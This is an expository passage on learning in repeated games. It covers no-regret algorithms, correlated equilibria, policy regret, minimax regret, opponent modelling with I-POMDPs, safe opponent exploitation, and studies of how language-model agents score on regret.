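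Such an algorithm has to randomise. Suppose a player has two actions, and an opponent who can predict its choice always gives the chosen action 0 points and the other 1 point. The player scores nothing, while choosing one of the two actions every time would have averaged at least half a point per round.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a simple no-regret algorithm, which keeps a running total for each action:

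1. After each round, the player works out what each action would have earned against the others' actual choices, and subtracts what it did earn.
2. It adds each difference to that action's total.
3. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, it may choose in any way.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The table follows three rounds.

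| Round | Player | Opponent | Total for rock | Total for paper | Total for scissors | Next probabilities (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | paper | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

In round 1, the player loses with rock. Paper would have tied, earning 0.5, and scissors would have won, earning 1. After three rounds the player has earned 0.5. Always playing paper or always playing scissors would have earned 2, so the player's regret is the difference, 1.5.

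The totals grow slowly because the player sets its probabilities so that multiplying each action's positive total by its expected change gives products that add up to zero. The sum of the squared positive totals therefore grows, on average, by no more than the sum of the squared changes in a single round. With payoffs between 0 and 1, that is at most K − 1 for K actions, since the chosen action's total does not change. After T rounds, the expected regret is at most √((K − 1)T), and the expected average regret is at most √((K − 1)/T). For 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the limit on expected average regret is about 0.045.

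Another algorithm, multiplicative weights, has a better bound. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ηG), where G is what the action would have earned so far and η is √(8 ln K / T). Its expected average regret is at most

√( ln K / (2T) ),

or 0.023 for three actions and 1,000 rounds. The difference matters most when there are many actions. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.059 for multiplicative weights and about 1 for regret matching, which guarantees nothing. As Hart and Mas-Colell point out, no method can guarantee that average regret shrinks faster than in proportion to 1/√T, because chance alone produces errors of that size against opponents who randomise with fixed probabilities.

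### Safety in the long run

A no-regret algorithm also secures the player's safety level in the long run, against any opponents:

1. A safety-level strategy earns at least vᵢ in expectation against every combination of the others' actions. It would therefore have averaged at least vᵢ against what they actually did.
2. This strategy is a mixture of fixed actions, so its average payoff is a weighted average of theirs. At least one fixed action must have averaged vᵢ or more.
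3. The player's own average falls short of the best fixed action's by exactly its average regret. It is therefore at least vᵢ minus the average regret.

Payoffs in the congestion game range from 2 to 6, so the bound must be multiplied by 4. An agent that uses multiplicative weights for 1,000 rounds has an expected average payoff of at least 3.53, close to its safety level of 3.6.

Unlike a safety-level strategy, the algorithm also exploits predictable opponents. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it earns at least 0.977 per round on average over 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.5 for the equilibrium strategy. Shoham and colleagues relate this to two requirements that Fudenberg and Levine proposed in 1995, both of which a no-regret algorithm meets. A learning rule should be "safe", earning at least the safety level, and "consistent", doing as well as a best response against an opponent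 who draws actions from a fixed distribution.

The guarantee takes many rounds to become useful, especially when some payoffs are extreme. In the stag hunt where a lone stag hunter loses 1,000, the bound on average regret after 1,000 rounds is 18.8, far more than the safety level of 7. The bound falls to 1 after about 350,000 rounds. Because the guarantee covers only average regret, it also gives little protection to an agent that cannot survive one bad round.

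### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Players who all use no-regret algorithms need not approach a Nash equilibrium, but they do approach weaker kinds of equilibrium. Aumann introduced one of these, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Imagine that a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known distribution ψ and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player who has heard its recommendation expects to gain by doing something else, provided that the others follow theirs. Formally, for every player i, recommended action j and alternative k,

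Σ over s with sᵢ = j of ψ(s) [ Uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(j, s₋ᵢ) ] ≤ 0.

In the congestion game, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which agent takes the fast line and send the other to the slow one. An agent told to take the fast line gets 6 by complying and 2 by switching, and an agent told to take the slow line gets 4 by complying and 3 by switching, so both comply. Each averages 5, compared with 3.6 in the mixed equilibrium. This arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Two agents who each tossed their own fair coin would share a line half the time.

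In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide before hearing the recommendation whether to follow it or commit to one fixed action. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors tells both players to make the same throw, picking each throw a third of the time. They always tie and earn 0.5. A player who committed to any one throw would also average 0.5, so nobody gains by opting out in advance. But a player told "rock" knows that the other will play rock, and can win with paper. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

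When every player's average regret is zero or less, no player would have done better by always playing one fixed action against the recorded play, so the recorded frequencies are by definition a coarse correlated equilibrium. Reaching a correlated equilibrium takes low swap regret, as *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) explains. Swap regret compares a player's earnings with what it would have earned under every rule for replacing one action with another, such as playing paper whenever it had played rock. Players who always tie in the way just described have no ordinary regret but a swap regret of 0.5 per round.

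In Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, a player who has just used action j either repeats it or switches to another action k. The probability of switching to k is proportional to how much more the player would have earned if it had used k every time it used j. If all players follow this procedure, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, but may not settle on a single equilibrium. The players need no mediator, because they can coordinate through the history they have all observed.

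Convergence can be fast when all players use a suitable algorithm. According to *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, recent work has found algorithms that keep such players' total swap regret below a fixed limit no matter how long they play. But in games with many successive moves, these algorithms can take time exponential in the size of the game tree.

These sets can be large, which is a drawback for forecasting. In the congestion game, agent 1's average payoff in a correlated equilibrium can be anything from 3.6 to 6.

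### Opponents who react

The main objection to regret is that it holds the other players' actions fixed, even though they may have been reacting to the player. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous action.

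A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The opponent cooperates once and then defects, and no fixed action would have earned more against those moves, so the player has no regret. A player who always cooperates earns 3 every round, which is about three times as much over a long game. This player still has a regret of 2 per round, because the opponent cooperated every time and defecting against those moves would have earned 5 each round.

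The player could never have earned 5 per round, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) write that the comparison has the opponent react to the player's original actions while the player "somehow manages to secretly play" others. They add that an algorithm can exploit this flaw if some action provokes the opponent into making every option equally bad in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating that action will have low regret but a terrible payoff.

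The same problem arises in Shoham and colleagues' game of Up and Down, where the first player eventually earns 3 per round by always choosing Up and only 2 by always choosing Down. Always choosing Down leaves no regret, but always choosing Up leaves a regret of 1 per round. This is because the second player learns to answer Up with Right, and Down would have earned 4 against Right. Shoham and colleagues conclude that "one cannot separate learning from teaching" when several agents adapt to one another. Each action earns a payoff and also gives the other agents evidence about what to expect, so a learning method that works in a passive environment may be a poor choice among other learners.

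The first player can do even better by teaching with a mixture of Up and Down. The second player gets 2 from Right when the first chooses Up, 1 from Left when the first chooses Down, and otherwise nothing, so Right is the better reply as long as the first player chooses Up more than a third of the time. By choosing Up just over a third of the time and Down otherwise, the first player can earn almost 3.67 per round from an opponent who learns.

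The reverse danger is that an opponent will steer an agent's own learning. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a learner non-manipulable if an opponent who varies their play can do no better in the long run than one who commits to a fixed mixed strategy. With a single learner, a no-regret algorithm has this property exactly when it has low swap regret. In Up and Down, such a learner playing second would limit the first player to about 3.67.

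This protection can fail when several independent learners face one strategic opponent, as when sellers' pricing programs deal with the owner of a marketplace. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that restore it, but every seller has to use them, and the algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can restore the protection in general unless problems in PPAD are easier than most researchers believe.

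### Policy regret

To account for reactions, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret. It compares the player's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned if the player had used it from the start and the others had reacted to that:

P(T) = max over a of [ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) ] − Σₜ uₜ(a¹, …, aᵗ).

Here uₜ is the player's payoff in round t as a function of all its actions so far, including their effect on the others. Against tit-for-tat, this reverses the ranking:

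| Player's strategy | Payoff per round | Regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | about 1 | 0 | about 2 |

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose a player has two actions. It must open with one of them with a probability of at least one half. An opponent could punish the player in every later round for opening with that action, and reward it in every later round for opening with the other. The player would then expect to lose at least half of the available payoff, whatever it did later. Choosing the first move more carefully does not solve the problem, because a different opponent might punish the other action.

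The problem becomes solvable if the opponent reacts only to the last m rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take an ordinary no-regret algorithm, have it repeat each chosen action for a whole batch of rounds, and then give it only the batch's average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, a batch of 100 rounds of cooperation averages at least 2.97 per round and a batch of defection at most 1.04, so the algorithm can learn to cooperate. Batching slows learning, however. If the original algorithm's average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the batched version's average policy regret shrinks in proportion to 1/∛T, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds instead of four.

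In games whose situation changes from move to move, learning may be hard even against an opponent with a short memory. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that the number of games a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of each game.

Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can also be incompatible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player gets 1/2 for repeating the action it used in the last two rounds and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it gets 0 whatever it does. Never switching gives the highest total payoff and no policy regret. But switching would have earned 1 in any given round, so ordinary regret is 1/2 per round, and the player can only have low ordinary regret by earning almost nothing.

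The conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret algorithms, whose choices hardly change in response to the last few rounds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that both players then have low policy regret too. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, two such players end up defecting. Neither has policy regret, because a short spell of cooperation would bring almost no response from the other. Minimising policy regret therefore favours cooperating with tit-for-tat, but not with another slow learner.

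In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) also object that policy regret compares the player only with fixed actions. Their measure, repeated policy regret, compares the player with strategies that respond to the history of play, such as tit-for-tat. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low repeated policy regret. In experiments with games such as the stag hunt, minimising this measure or a simplified version of it could lead to more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

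The broader comparison needs stronger assumptions. Liu and colleagues prove that repeated policy regret can stay low only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and if neither it nor the opponents respond to every detail of the past. A designer can limit the measure to comparison strategies that change slowly, but cannot control how long someone else's program keeps retaliating for a past move.

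### Minimax regret and the traveller's dilemma

An agent can also use regret to make a single choice before it has observed the other agents. For each of its possible actions, it calculates how much less that action would earn than the best reply to each thing the others might do. It then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is the minimax regret rule, which Leonard Savage and Jürg Niehans proposed independently for decisions under uncertainty.

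In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag falls short by 7 if its partner hunts hare, and an agent that hunts hare falls short by 1 if its partner hunts stag. Among pure strategies, the rule therefore selects hare, which is also the safety-level strategy. But if the stag is worth 900, an agent that hunts hare could fall short by 892, so the rule selects stag, even though the safety-level strategy is still hare.

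*Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) applies the rule to the traveller's dilemma. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage and asks each to name a sum from $2 to $100. If they name the same sum, each receives it. If they name different sums, each receives the lower one, with a $2 bonus for the traveller who named it and a $2 penalty for the other.

The best request against someone who asks for $100 is $99, which pays $101. The best request against $99 is $98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both players to ask for $2. Asking for $2 is also the safety-level strategy, because anyone who asks for more gets nothing if the other player asks for $2.

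Minimax regret leads to a very different choice. A traveller who asks for $96 or more never gets over $3 less than the best reply would have earned. Asking for $95 falls $4 short if the other traveller asks for $100, and lower requests can fall further short. If both travellers then limit themselves to requests from $96 to $100 and apply the rule again, $97 is best, with a largest shortfall of $2.

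Halpern and Pass compare this with a contest among members of the Game Theory Society. Of 45 entrants who named a single sum, 33 asked for $95 or more and only three asked for $2. When the organisers matched every entry against all the others, $97 did best, averaging $85.09, and $2 did worst, averaging $3.92. Raising the bonus and penalty does not change the equilibrium, but it lowers the sum that minimax regret selects. When they are $20 instead of $2, repeating the rule gives $61, and when they are $50, it gives $2. In another experiment, people also asked for high sums when the penalty was low, but moved down to $2 over several rounds when it was high.

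The rule depends heavily on which opponents the agent considers possible. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it selects defection in every round because it allows for an opponent who starts by defecting and then cooperates only as long as the agent defects. Halpern and Pass call such an opponent extremely unreasonable. If the agent considers only opponents who play tit-for-tat up to some round and then defect for good, and the game is long enough, the rule selects tit-for-tat until the last round. The agent doesn't have to assign probabilities to its opponents, but its designer still has to decide which ones to include.

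### The regret of language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models. In each round, a model saw what every action would have earned in all previous rounds, then stated the probability that it would choose each action. The prompt did not mention regret or explain how to use the history. The tests included payoff sequences that the researchers generated, six standard two-player games repeated 20 times each, and 100 random games with three or four players.

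In most of these tests, the models' average regret fell over time, and GPT-4's was sometimes lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. But a finite experiment cannot show that average regret would eventually approach zero, and in longer tests it fell slowly. Over 500 rounds with random payoffs and a summarised history, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85. At that rate, playing ten times as many rounds would reduce average regret by only 29 per cent.

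The models did worse against a simple adversary that looked at their stated probabilities and always made the more likely action the bad one. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo showed no reliable sign of falling average regret over 20 runs. They also failed when the better action alternated from round to round with some noise, although GPT-4 had spotted the pattern without noise. No-regret algorithms are attractive because their guarantee holds against any opponent, and these models lacked that guarantee.

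Low regret in these tests also doesn't guarantee good play. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more in the current round, so an agent's average regret can approach zero only if it almost always defects.

Agents outside the laboratory often learn only what their chosen action earned, so they must also explore, which makes the task harder. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on such tasks. The 27-billion-parameter model correctly explained how to choose in 87 per cent of cases, but in 58 per cent of those it then took the action that looked best among those it had already tried. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning lowered the regret of the two smaller versions.

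Developers can also train a model directly to have low regret. Park and colleagues did this with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and the trained models succeeded on the two kinds of sequence on which GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that a one-layer network trained this way can learn a smoothed version of fictitious play, which occasionally picks actions other than the best-looking one. However, a model trained to minimise ordinary regret would learn to defect against tit-for-tat. To get it to cooperate there, a developer has to train it against opponents that react to its actions and score it by the payoff it earns.

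## Modelling the other agents and responding to the model

A no-regret algorithm doesn't need an account of why the other agents act as they do. An agent that has one can predict their next moves and choose a best response without working out an equilibrium, as Kadane and Larkey recommended. AI researchers call this opponent modelling, even when the "opponent" is a partner. Shoham and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop. The agent starts with a model of the other's strategy, plays a best response to it, observes what the other does, updates the model and repeats. In fictitious play, the model is just a count of the other's past actions.

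### Updating beliefs about a partner

Suppose an agent plays the stag hunt repeatedly with one partner and assumes the partner is one of three types. A steady partner hunts stag 95 per cent of the time, a random partner 50 per cent and a cautious partner 10 per cent. The agent starts by giving each type a probability of 1/3.

After each hunt, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have done what the partner just did, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the partner hunts stag in the first round, the steady type's new probability is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.61. The table shows how the probabilities change when the partner hunts stag three times in a row.

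| Stag hunts seen | Steady | Random | Cautious | Chance of stag next | Payoff from stag | Payoff from hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 4.65 | 7.52 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 7.61 | 7.85 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 8.03 | 7.89 |

The agent's best response is to hunt hare until the partner has hunted stag three times. The chance that the partner will hunt stag again is then above seven-eighths, so the agent switches to stag. If the partner hunted hare in the fourth round, that chance would drop to 0.68 and the agent would go back to hare.

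Equilibrium analysis allows both stag and hare in this game, while the model always gives the agent a definite choice, though that choice depends on the agent's prior. An agent that started with a probability of 0.6 for the steady type and 0.2 for each of the others would switch to stag after two rounds instead of three.

Two agents that both reasoned as in the table would never catch a stag. Both would start by hunting hare, and each would take the other's choice as evidence of caution. Their models treat a partner's type as fixed, so neither agent accounts for how its own moves affect the other's beliefs.

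### Planning with beliefs about beliefs

A more ambitious model includes what the other agent knows and wants. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) builds one by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan when an agent cannot see the true state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. An ordinary POMDP represents other agents only as random noise in how the world changes.

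The extended version, the interactive POMDP or I-POMDP, has these components:

- **Interactive states.** Each one combines a state of the physical world with a possible model of the other agent.
- **Joint actions.** The outcome depends on what both agents do.
- **A transition function.** It gives the probability of each change in the physical world after a joint action. An agent cannot alter another's beliefs directly, but can change what the other observes.
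- **Observations and their probabilities.** An agent never sees the other's model, only evidence about it.
- **Rewards.** They normally depend on the physical state and both agents' actions.

Some models of the other agent are simple, such as one in which it picks all its actions equally often. In others, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call intentional, the other agent has its own beliefs and preferences and acts rationally on them. To update its beliefs, the modelling agent first uses each model to predict what the other agent will do and observe, and how the other agent's beliefs will change. It then adjusts the probabilities of the interactive states to fit its own observation.

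Their example is a game in which two agents face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent gains 10 for opening the door with the prize, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which seems to come from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is randomly reset.

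After one growl from the left, an agent should not open the right-hand door, because it would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door earns 6.7 on average. But if the other agent opened a door between the growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. The probability is then only 0.85, and an agent that overlooks the other agent's action will open the right-hand door and lose 6.5 on average.

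Each agent therefore needs to predict when the other will open a door, which depends on what the other has heard. Doors creak when they open, but an agent hears this correctly only 90 per cent of the time. An agent that has heard a growl and no creak puts the chance that the other will open a door next at about 3 per cent. An agent that treats the other as noise always puts this chance at 20 per cent. In games of two or three rounds, the agent with the better model has a higher expected payoff.

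Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi objected to using equilibria to control an agent because a game may have several, and because an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it believes that the others may not follow it. An I-POMDP avoids both problems, because an agent can look for a best response to whatever it believes about the others. However, the designer must choose a prior over models instead of an equilibrium, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open how to do this.

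### Why the nesting has to stop

An intentional model may include the other agent's beliefs about the first agent, which may include the first agent's beliefs about the other, and so on without end. No program can update an infinite hierarchy of beliefs exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the hierarchy from the bottom, much as in level-k theory. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it faces. The designer adds levels in this way up to some limit.

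The amount of computation rises steeply with each level. With M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve roughly Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand with ten models and three levels. Each POMDP may be very hard to solve.

An agent with a limited hierarchy may also fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, because it can model only agents below its own level. Adding levels raises this limit but doesn't remove it. An agent that could model every opponent would have to model those that were modelling it. This creates a self-reference problem like the one that makes it impossible to write a program that decides whether any given program will halt.

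### When the true opponent is outside the model

Bayes' rule can make an agent confident in a wrong model, because it only compares the models the agent considers. Suppose the partner in the stag hunt alternates between stag and hare. An agent that considers only the steady, random and cautious types will become almost certain that the partner is random, because that type fits the record better than the other two. It will hunt hare every time and average 7.5, when it could have averaged 8 by matching the partner's choice each round.

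A designer could add an alternating type, but cannot list every possible program. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem offers little help here because it requires a grain of truth in each player's prior, and the true opponent may itself be a learner with a model of the agent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) identifies policy drift as a further difficulty. The other agents keep updating their strategies, so much of the record describes strategies they no longer use.

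*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the missing grain of truth by constructing a set of models that includes agents like the one doing the modelling. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that gives some probability to every computable world. No program can compute the method's predictions exactly, so a world containing another agent that uses it is not one of these computable worlds. The paper adds an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the predictor's own predictions. Programs with access to this oracle can describe worlds that contain such agents, and the predictor averages over these programs.

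The paper proves that a predictor of this kind exists, so it is logically possible for agents that model each other this way to each have a grain of truth. But no real computer could run the full method, and a designer who approximates it has to decide again which opponents to leave out.

### Exploiting a model without being exploited

In a zero-sum game, an opponent can exploit an agent that relies on its model of how the opponent plays. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the agent's model predicts 50 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. If the model is right, always playing paper scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, and may have played rock often at first to lure the agent into playing paper.

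A simple compromise is to play paper with probability 0.2 and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This earns 0.05 against the model and loses at most 0.2 on average. The agent can earn 0.1 against the model, with the same maximum average loss, by playing rock with probability 0.333, paper with 0.533 and scissors with 0.133. This strategy does better because it takes the extra probability for paper entirely from scissors, the worst reply to the model.

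Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a systematic way to make this compromise. The designer chooses a probability p and solves a modified game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise do anything. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a restricted Nash response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it changes twice as p rises:

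| Trust in the model (p) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff against the model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. If one did, it would also earn more in the modified game, so the restricted Nash response would not be a best response there.

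They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. For each of seven poker programs, they built a model from the program's recorded play, typically 5 million hands, and computed an approximate best response to it. They also computed a restricted Nash response for each program, choosing p so that the worst-case loss was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Each strategy then played all seven programs and an eighth, CFR5, which was close to equilibrium. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

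| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
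| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The best responses won heavily against weak programs but did badly against others. A60 was weak enough to lose to CFR5 by 93, but it beat every best response built for a different program. The restricted responses won much less against A60 and A80 than the best responses did, but had positive averages against the whole field. CFR5 averaged 56 without modelling any opponent, so the restricted responses were worth using mainly against the programs they were built for or similar ones.

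An agent often won't know which program it faces. Johanson and colleagues therefore let a learning algorithm choose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. They tested this against two independently developed programs that had not been used to build the counter-strategies. The restricted responses won more than a near-equilibrium player did, while the best responses did poorly. But the counter-strategies relied on millions of recorded hands, which the developer of an agent that faces unfamiliar opponents may not have.

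### Risking only past winnings

A restricted Nash response can lose money in every round if the model is wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied how an agent can exploit opponents in a repeated two-player zero-sum game and still expect at least the value of the game per round on average. Their central idea is to risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away:

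1. The agent keeps a balance, which starts at zero.
2. In each round, it picks the strategy that earns the most against its model, from among those whose worst-case payoff is below the value of the game by no more than the balance.
3. It works out what this strategy earns on average against the action the opponent actually took, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the difference to the balance.

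The agent never risks more than its balance, so the balance can't fall below zero. Its total expected payoff is therefore at least the value of the game times the number of rounds.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the balance stays at zero because every action ties on average with the equilibrium strategy, so the agent can't safely exploit even an opponent who always plays rock. Things change if the opponent has a fourth action, forfeiting, which gives the agent a payoff of 1 whatever the agent does. One forfeit raises the balance to 1, which is enough for the agent to play paper for a round. If the opponent plays rock in that round, the balance rises to 2.

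The balance must not include points won by luck. Suppose an agent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors plays the equilibrium strategy in round 1 and, if it wins, risks that point by playing paper in round 2. It wins round 1 a third of the time, and an opponent who expects paper can then take the point back. But the agent gets nothing back when it loses round 1. Its expected total over the two rounds is therefore −1/3, so the exploitation is not safe.

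The method also needs an equilibrium strategy to start from. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that successful programs for large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em have only approximate equilibrium strategies, and they extend safe exploitation to these. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, which requires only that trying to exploit an opponent not make the agent more exploitable than it was under its original strategy. This is more practical in large games, but it protects the agent only as well as the original strategy did.

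In general-sum games, an opponent's mistakes may hurt both players, so it is harder for an agent to accumulate winnings that it can later risk. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* instead lets the designer set how much confidence to place in the prediction of the opponent's play and how much worst-case payoff the agent may give up.

### Three requirements for a learning agent

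Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out what a learning agent should achieve in a repeated two-player game with known payoffs. The designer chooses a class of target opponents and a margin of error ε. With high probability, the agent's average payoff must then meet three requirements:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against any target opponent, it is within ε of what a best response would earn.
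- **Compatibility.** Against a copy of the agent, it is within ε of the player's lowest payoff in any equilibrium that is not worse for one player and no better for the other than some other equilibrium.
- **Safety.** Against anyone, it is no more than ε below the safety level.

In the stag hunt, an agent that meets these requirements averages nearly 9 per round with a copy of itself, because the equilibrium that pays 9 is better for both players than any other. It averages nearly 7 or more with anyone else. The agent must reach these averages within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

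Powers and Shoham's algorithm meets the requirements when the target opponents are those who draw every action from the same fixed distribution. It works in stages:

1. It starts as a "bully", committing to the mixed strategy that would earn it the most if the opponent learned to play a best response.
2. If this does not pay well enough, it begins trying best responses to the opponent's past play.
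3. After a trial period, it compares the opponent's early and recent actions. If the frequencies are close, it plays a best response to them from then on.
4. Otherwise it keeps bullying if that has worked, and if not, it responds to the opponent's recent play.
5. Whenever its average payoff falls too far below the safety level, it plays its safety-level strategy for a while.

The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with 1/ε³, so halving the margin ε requires eight times as many rounds. In a tournament across many kinds of game, scored on the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds, the algorithm did better than its rivals against every opponent except a copy of itself. Against the algorithm, a pure bully scored higher than the algorithm did, because the algorithm gives way to bullies. An agent that meets each counterpart only a few times would get little from a guarantee that takes so long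 to apply.

Even within the target class, an agent can't always guarantee a best response from the first round. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, describe two opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. The other cooperates until the agent first cooperates, then defects forever. Whichever move the agent makes first, it would cause one of these opponents to defect forever, and it can't know which one it faces. Powers and colleagues therefore require a best response only to the situation that remains after an initial period of experimentation. They also provide algorithms for games with more than two players and for opponents that react to a limited number of past rounds, such as tit-for-tat.

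The safety requirement can also leave an agent open to exploitation. In Powers and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver gets 4 for daring while the other yields, 1 for yielding to a daring driver, 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. The safety level is 1, and an agent can secure it against a driver who always dares only by yielding. A driver who knows that the agent insists on its safety level can therefore dare every time and collect 4. Two algorithms with this guarantee can't be in equilibrium with each other in this game, because either player would gain by switching to constant daring.

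### Learning to cooperate with people

A later algorithm, S++, similarly aims to cooperate with like-minded partners, exploit weak opponents and limit its losses. It chooses among a set of ready-made strategies, including several equilibrium strategies and a simple learning rule. Its developers compared it with 24 other algorithms in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and only S++ was among the best on all six of their measures. Algorithms that minimise regret did poorly, as one might expect when partners react to what an agent does.

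S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In four repeated games, people paired with S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

The developers then let players send each other messages from a fixed list before each round. They extended S++ into S#, which announces its plans and uses its partner's messages to choose a strategy. Across three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell whether their partner was a person.

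Two copies of S# cooperated more than either of the other pairings. S# usually carried out the plans it announced and kept cooperating once cooperation began. Many people broke off cooperation that was working, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. The messages helped partly because S# chooses among a few complete strategies, which it can describe in terms a person understands. A model with millions of learned parameters does not come with such descriptions.

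### Inferring a counterpart in context

Language models and other sequence models can adapt to another agent by reading the record of play, without changing their parameters. *StratFormer* (2026) uses this ability in a single transformer that both estimates the opponent's strategy and chooses a response, tasks usually split between two modules. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model reads transcripts of past negotiations and simulates the other negotiator, so that the agent can respond to the simulated behaviour. The simulation reflects the opponent's average behaviour over time, as in fictitious play.

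*SAGE* (2026) gives a language model an equilibrium strategy as a reference and two short summaries of the opponent's behaviour, one covering the whole history and the other only recent play, which helps when the opponent's policy drifts. The language model decides whether and how to depart from the reference. In a restricted Nash response, by contrast, the designer controls this departure through p and can calculate the worst-case loss.

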